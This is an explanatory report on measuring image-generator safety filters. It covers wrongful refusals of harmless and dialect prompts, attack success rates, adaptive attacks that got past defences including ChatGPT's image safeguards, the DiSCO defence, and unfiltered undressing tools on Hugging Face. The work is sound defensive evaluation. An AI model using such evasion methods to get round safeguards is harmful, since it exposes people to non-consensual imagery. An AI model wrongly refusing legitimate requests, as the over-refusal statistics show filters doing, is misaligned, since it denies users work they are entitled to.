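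Refusing a "harmless" copyright prompt from OVERT was not always a mistake. The three judging models found harmful content in 17% to 25% of the pictures that Imagen 3, FLUX, Stable Diffusion and the developers' DALL·E 3 produced from these prompts. The prompts are also labeled on the assumption that educational use of protected material is fair, so a company with a stricter policy would label some of them differently. Cheng and colleagues show how to generate a test that fits such a policy by changing the instructions to Gemini. When they allowed only works by dead authors, the new prompts asked for *Hamlet*, Mozart and Van Gogh.

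They also tried rewriting harmless prompts to avoid refusals. For sexual content, this cut the refusal rate from 37% to 7% on the DALL·E website, but only from 68% to 51% with Imagen 3. Human judges found that a third of these rewritten prompts had lost their original meaning, as had more than half of those about illegal activities. A user who asks for a picture of a lesson about forgery, for example, may avoid a refusal but get a picture of something else.

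These systems are old, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to current services. The method remains useful because difficult requests can account for most wrongful refusals even when they are rare. Suppose 1% of a service's harmless requests resemble those in OVERT, and a filter refuses 18.5% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.28%, and about two thirds of the wrongful refusals come from that 1%. The people making these requests might be nurses, sex educators, crime novelists or history teachers, who would be wrongly refused repeatedly.

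### Users who write in a dialect

Wrongful refusals can also depend on how someone writes. Kim and colleagues had a language model translate the prompts from their filter test into five other varieties of English, then ran the same three filters on all of them. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | Latent Guard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
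| Standard American | 71.6% / 15.6% | 37.3% / 3.8% | 30.0% / 0.2% |
| African American | 88.1% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 8.1% | 26.9% / 0.1% |
| Chicano | 76.1% / 43.8% | 45.2% / 2.8% | 28.2% / 0.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 74.1% / 21.3% | 41.9% / 8.6% | 28.5% / 0.3% |
| Indian | 69.4% / 15.7% | 34.6% / 1.3% | 29.8% / 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 73.2% / 8.0% | 41.7% / 6.5% | 25.4% / 0.2% |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged almost three times as many harmless prompts in Chicano English as in standard English, and twice as many in African American English. One of these prompts, which describes a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it, scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. But Indian English did not change the false-positive rate, and Jamaican English halved it.

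OpenAI's service, by contrast, hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any variety of English, but it missed harmful ones more often in dialect, especially in Jamaican and African American English. In a small test of other languages, its recall also fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian.

Latent Guard's higher false-positive rates in three of the dialects hurt users, because it refuses more of their harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues also describe the filter as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, but catching more harmful prompts is correct, even if the filter did so by reacting to the dialect.

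To test whether filters react to any unfamiliar text, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until their embeddings had moved as far as the dialect versions' had. Across five sets of random errors, NSFW-T's false-positive rate changed by less than half a percentage point, compared with 28 points for Chicano English, so something about the dialect itself must have triggered the filter.

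Typing errors, the control, explain more of the change in the other two filters. They raised Latent Guard's false-positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, about as much as dialect did or more. They accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points of recall that OpenAI's service lost on Jamaican English, and 1.2 of the 3.1 points it lost on African American English. Unfamiliar spelling therefore seems to be a large part of the problem for these two filters.

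Methods that change a request instead of refusing it can have the same fault. PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety embedding to the prompt, noticeably moved the picture away from a harmless request in 20% of cases in standard English and 50% in Chicano English. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers noise removal away from harmful concepts, did so in fewer than 1% of cases in every variety of English. The measure, a drop in CLIP similarity, also counts ordinary changes of style or layout, but the difference between the two methods is large.

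A language model generated the dialect prompts, and no native speakers checked them. The researchers translated them back and found that their meaning had barely changed, but this does not show that anyone would write that way. A company would need prompts from real users to measure its own error rates.

The most likely cause is too little dialect in the training data. Kim and colleagues retrained NSFW-T's underlying network, DistilBERT, on different mixtures of prompts, keeping the total number the same. They scored each variety's harmful and harmless prompts separately and repeated every training run ten times.

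| Training data | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group | Average difference in false-positive rate from standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | 95.0% | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% standard English | 97.7% | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| The same, with dialects shown more often | 98.7% | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| 99% standard English | 99.95% | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 100.0% | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

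A more complex method that concentrates training on the group with the worst results did hardly better than showing the dialect prompts more often. Replacing 1% of the training prompts with dialect prompts almost removed the difference. Based on the dataset sizes given, that is about 40 prompts, which any company could collect.

Fixing this problem will probably be harder outside the experiment. Accuracy near 100% suggests that the test was easy, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from separate collections that a classifier can tell apart by style. A few dozen examples may not be enough for real requests near the policy's boundary. The results for 99.5% also varied widely between runs.

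The more dependable lesson is to measure false positives separately for each group, because an overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If 5% of a service's users wrote in Chicano English and the rest in standard English, NSFW-T would refuse nearly half of the smaller group's requests, but its overall false-positive rate would rise only from 15.6% to 17.0%.

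## Testing for evasion and for gaps in coverage

Error rates on ordinary requests show how well a filter works when people accept a refusal. But someone who wants a nude picture of a classmate may reword the request until it gets through, or switch to a generator with no filter. A company therefore has to test its filters against people who try to get around them, and find out which requests and pictures the filters never check.

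### Attack success rate

The usual measure of resistance to deliberate evasion is the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attack prompts that end in a forbidden picture}}{\text{all attack prompts}}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) means little without the same figure for the unprotected generator, because weak attacks give a low ASR against any system. If 60 of 100 prompts work without a filter and 15 work with it, the filter stopped 75% of the attacks that would have worked, not 85%, which counts the 40 prompts that failed without it.

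An ASR usually counts one attempt per prompt, but a determined user makes many. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $a$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-a)^k$$

If attempts were independent, an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% would give a user a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Real attempts are not independent, since one check may stop every version of a request, or a refusal may help the user choose the next wording. Either way, a company can reduce the number of attempts, $k$, by suspending accounts that keep retrying refused requests.

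### Why a fixed test set overstates safety

Researchers write a benchmark's prompts before they know which filter it will test. A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the filter stops known attacks, but real attackers can watch what it refuses and change their approach.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on text-based AI agents. Some defences with a low ASR on fixed attacks had an ASR of up to 50% when the attacks were optimised against them. For each defence, the paper compares the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive one, which is more informative than an average because an attacker can choose the method that works best. Image filters also have this weakness. GuardT2I, for example, still let through 9% to 16% of attempts by attackers who had adapted to it.

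A tester should know how the defence works and design attacks to defeat it. Otherwise a good result may last only until someone finds an attack that works. *AEGIS* (2026) tested a defence that acts inside the image generator against attackers with full knowledge of it. They partly avoided triggering the defence, but the pictures they got were no longer unsafe. This is better evidence than a fixed benchmark, although the defence's own developers ran the attack, and an attack can fail because it is weak. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that in 2026 researchers got past the image safeguards of ChatGPT, a leading commercial system.

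### DiSCO and the harm that remains

In *DiSCO*, Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that adds words to the end of a prompt. The defence needs no access to the generator's internals, so a business that rents a generator could use it.

To prepare DiSCO, people label 25 safe and 25 unsafe pictures from the generator. When a detector later flags a user's picture, a language model proposes several ways to extend the prompt. The generator draws a rough picture for each, and CLIP converts it into an embedding $h$. DiSCO then compares $h$ with eight pictures from each group:

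$$J = (1-\lambda)\,\overline{\cos}(h, \text{safe}) - \lambda\,\overline{\cos}(h, \text{unsafe})$$

The bars mark averages, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. Suppose one candidate has an average similarity of 0.60 to the safe pictures and 0.50 to the unsafe ones, while a second has 0.55 and 0.35. Their scores are 0.05 and 0.10, so DiSCO ranks the second higher. It keeps the four best candidates, extends them again, and stops after 12 added tokens and 180 rough pictures. The generator then makes a full-quality picture from the best prompt.

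The researchers used 1,439 attack prompts from four earlier studies, all designed to produce nudity, and checked the generated images with NudeNet. They tested DiSCO on four unprotected generators and on four existing defences for Stable Diffusion 1.4. SLD-Max and SAFREE intervene during generation, while RECE and ESD change the model itself. The last column gives the prompt set on which the protected system did worst.

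| System | Average ASR | Average ASR with DiSCO | Worst set with DiSCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.1% | 46.2% | 73.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42.7% | 28.1% | 73.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.9% | 9.8% | 26.7% |
| Flux | 40.7% | 22.1% | 63.9% |
| SLD-Max | 40.7% | 23.0% | 48.4% |
| SAFREE | 28.3% | 12.6% | 27.0% |
| RECE | 12.7% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| ESD | 11.7% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

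Across all eight systems, DiSCO reduced the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8%, but the rate was still far higher than that on the worst sets.

Even these figures may be too favourable, because the attack prompts were fixed. In a separate test on 340 prompts that had all produced nudity, adding random words reduced the ASR from 100% to 73.2%, and DiSCO reduced it to 63.1%. Most of the reduction therefore came from simply changing the prompt and generating a new image. An attacker who knew about DiSCO could look for prompts that still work after such changes. The researchers also tried an automated attack that, like DiSCO, extends the prompt, and DiSCO more than offset its effect on seven of eight systems. But that attack targeted the systems without DiSCO, so it did not adapt to the defence either.

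The main test used NudeNet both to trigger DiSCO and to score the result, so any nudity NudeNet missed counted as safe. An operator with the same detector could block every flagged picture and get an ASR of zero by this measure. DiSCO's advantage over blocking is that more users receive a picture, but the operator should check that picture too and block it if the detector flags it again. DiSCO's search also takes 72 to 140 seconds per flagged prompt, much longer than most users would wait.

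### Results for each harm and each layer

Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues also ran the four defences on ordinary prompts from I2P, without any attack, and classified the pictures with Q16, a broader classifier. Each cell shows the share of pictures Q16 flagged without DiSCO, then with it.

| Harm | SLD-Max | RECE |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 4.3% / 0.6% | 18.9% / 8.4% |
| Self-harm | 8.0% / 1.6% | 37.5% / 19.9% |
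| Violence | 14.6% / 6.0% | 40.1% / 24.2% |
| Shocking content | 15.5% / 6.1% | 50.6% / 29.8% |
| Average of all seven harms | 9.8% / 3.1% | 35.6% / 18.4% |

RECE was much better than SLD-Max at resisting the nudity attacks but much worse at preventing violent pictures. A company that tested only for nudity might choose RECE and release many more violent pictures. The results also depend on which classifier checks the pictures. On the sexual prompts, NudeNet flagged fewer of RECE's pictures than of SLD-Max's (2.0% against 5.2%), while Q16 flagged more than four times as many of RECE's as of SLD-Max's.

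A defence against one harm can cause another. DiSCO's added words sometimes introduce subjects that are common in the training data, including the Minions. A picture of the Minions passes a nudity test but may infringe a film studio's copyright.

An ASR for the whole system doesn't show which check stopped the attacks. If the image check blocked nearly all of them, a new generator whose images it misclassifies could leave the service almost unprotected. A tester can measure what each check catches by recording its verdict on every attempt, including those an earlier check blocked, much as OpenAI did for the prompt and image checks of Images 2.0.

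### Open-weight models without a filter

These tests assume the filter is running, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can delete the filter, and anyone who builds a service on the model can leave it out.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined Spaces, free demonstrations on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that let visitors run an AI model in a web browser. The researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and used a language model to review the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed evidence of an output filter, usually Stable Diffusion's old safety checker, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Because a code review could miss safeguards built into the models themselves, they also tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces. Given an AI-generated picture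 of a person and one plain request to undress them, seven of the nine models complied.

Researchers put decoy image editors on the site for a week to see what people ask for. The decoys logged each request and returned an error message instead of an image. They received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable individuals, so a blocklist of celebrities would have protected very few of the people shown.

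Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such tools, since they did not advertise the decoys as sexual. But the figure is a share of requests, not users. Everyone received an error, so the same person may have tried several wordings, and the researchers kept no account data that could show this. A vision-language model classified the requests, and humans checked a subset. It is unclear how many of the pictured people were real.

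Precision would be much less of a problem on such a service. Amazon Rekognition's measured error rates imply a precision of 1.3% at a base rate of one in 1,000, but 97% at a base rate of 73%.

The host could also check the Spaces themselves. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a later prototype that tests Spaces automatically and finds those that can produce non-consensual intimate imagery.

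Some people share models altered to draw one particular person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the sharing site Civitai, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. One person depicted under that tag had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also hand-labelled a smaller set of Stable Diffusion and Flux variants from Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the 2,083 that targeted a real person, 96% targeted a woman.

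These figures cover only models and downloads, and one downloaded model can produce any number of pictures. They also exclude models shared in private groups. Creators tagged only 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai's rules against sexual depictions of real people gave them a reason to hide a sexual purpose.

### Gaps inside a filtered service

Filters on a company's own service can also leave gaps. An English-only test may cover very little, since the decoy experiment involved 33 languages, not counting dialects. The language of the request affects the prompt check far more than the image check, which receives the same kind of picture for requests in any language. A company can therefore rely more on the image check for languages in which its prompt check does badly.

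A video filter's coverage also depends on how many frames it checks. If a filter examines one frame every $s$ seconds and a forbidden scene lasts $d$ seconds, the chance that it checks at least one frame of the scene is $d/s$, up to a maximum of 1. With one frame every five seconds, a one-second scene has only a 20% chance of being checked. Checking all 240 frames of a ten-second clip would close this gap but create more false alarms. If each frame had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 21% of harmless clips would trigger at least one. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the real figure should be lower, but an operator has to measure it on whole clips. A frame check also does not cover the soundtrack, which may contain an imitation of a real person's voice.

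Some harms have no category in a moderation service. OpenAI's free service has none for deceptive pictures of real people or for copyrighted characters, and it checks for hate and for sexual content involving minors only in text. Changing a threshold cannot help with a harm that the service does not check for. A company can find these gaps before testing by listing every harm its policy forbids and naming the check that covers it in prompts, uploads, finished pictures and video.

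### Images that testers may not create

A company can test its safeguards against intimate deepfakes with pictures of invented adults or volunteers, but it has no similar option for child sexual abuse imagery. British law covers realistic synthetic images of children as well as photographs, so a tester whose prompt got past a safeguard could commit a crime by generating the image. According to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, developers therefore cannot identify when safeguards fail or verify that a fix works. They can test separately whether a system blocks adult nudity and whether it recognises children, but passing both tests does not prove that it blocks sexual images of children.

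In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers. Ministers could designate AI developers and charities as testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. A letter from the responsible minister, Hanson's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), extends the plan to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that a group of experts would oversee the work, protect the data and support the researchers' wellbeing.

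Such a defence lets approved organisations test a model before release. Previously, the authorities could often act only after someone had shared an image. The defence does not oblige a developer to test, and it depends on regulations that name the testers and set the conditions. A British defence also offers no protection under another country's law, which matters for companies that build models abroad.

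Testing before release does not cover models that users alter afterwards. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A hosting service is not liable for a tool that a user uploads if the service did not know about the tool and removes it promptly after finding out. The offence was not yet in force when the act became law.

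Investigators may eventually be able to check a suspect model without generating images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes looking for traces of illegal training images in the model's parameters and embeddings, but leaves controlled experiments to future work.

### Whether misuse moves elsewhere

If a filter stops $B$ attempts and a share $d$ of them succeed on another service, it prevents $B(1-d)$ harmful results. A filter that stopped 1,000 attempts would prevent 900 harmful results if $d$ were 10%, but only 100 if $d$ were 90%. The dispute over whether filters reduce harm is mostly about how large $d$ is.

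The Grok affair suggests that many people misuse a tool only when it is easy. Open-weight models had been available for years, but millions of sexualised pictures appeared within days once users could request them in a reply on X. Publicity and imitation probably also contributed, but a filter on that service could have stopped many people who had never downloaded a model. Hosts can also help reduce misuse. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, a category the site banned and actively policed, while models of adult women were plentiful. A few accounts supplied many of the celebrity models, including one that had uploaded 975, so banning those accounts could slow the supply.

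The opposing argument is that casual users no longer need technical skill to avoid a filter. One person can alter a model and others can download it. Celebrity models on Civitai have been downloaded about 430 times each on average. With Spaces, users don't even need to download a model. The decoy requests show strong demand for editing tools without filters, but they don't show whether those users had first tried ChatGPT or Gemini. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed only some of the models for sexual deepfakes of celebrities that Transformer's journalists had flagged.

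The Oxford study and the decoy experiment did not track people across services, so neither gives a value for $d$. Researchers could estimate it by running decoys for several months and checking whether sexual requests to them rise when a large service tightens its filters. Until then, the evidence from Grok supports keeping filters on popular services, and the evidence from Spaces supports adding them to free tools that are just as easy to use.
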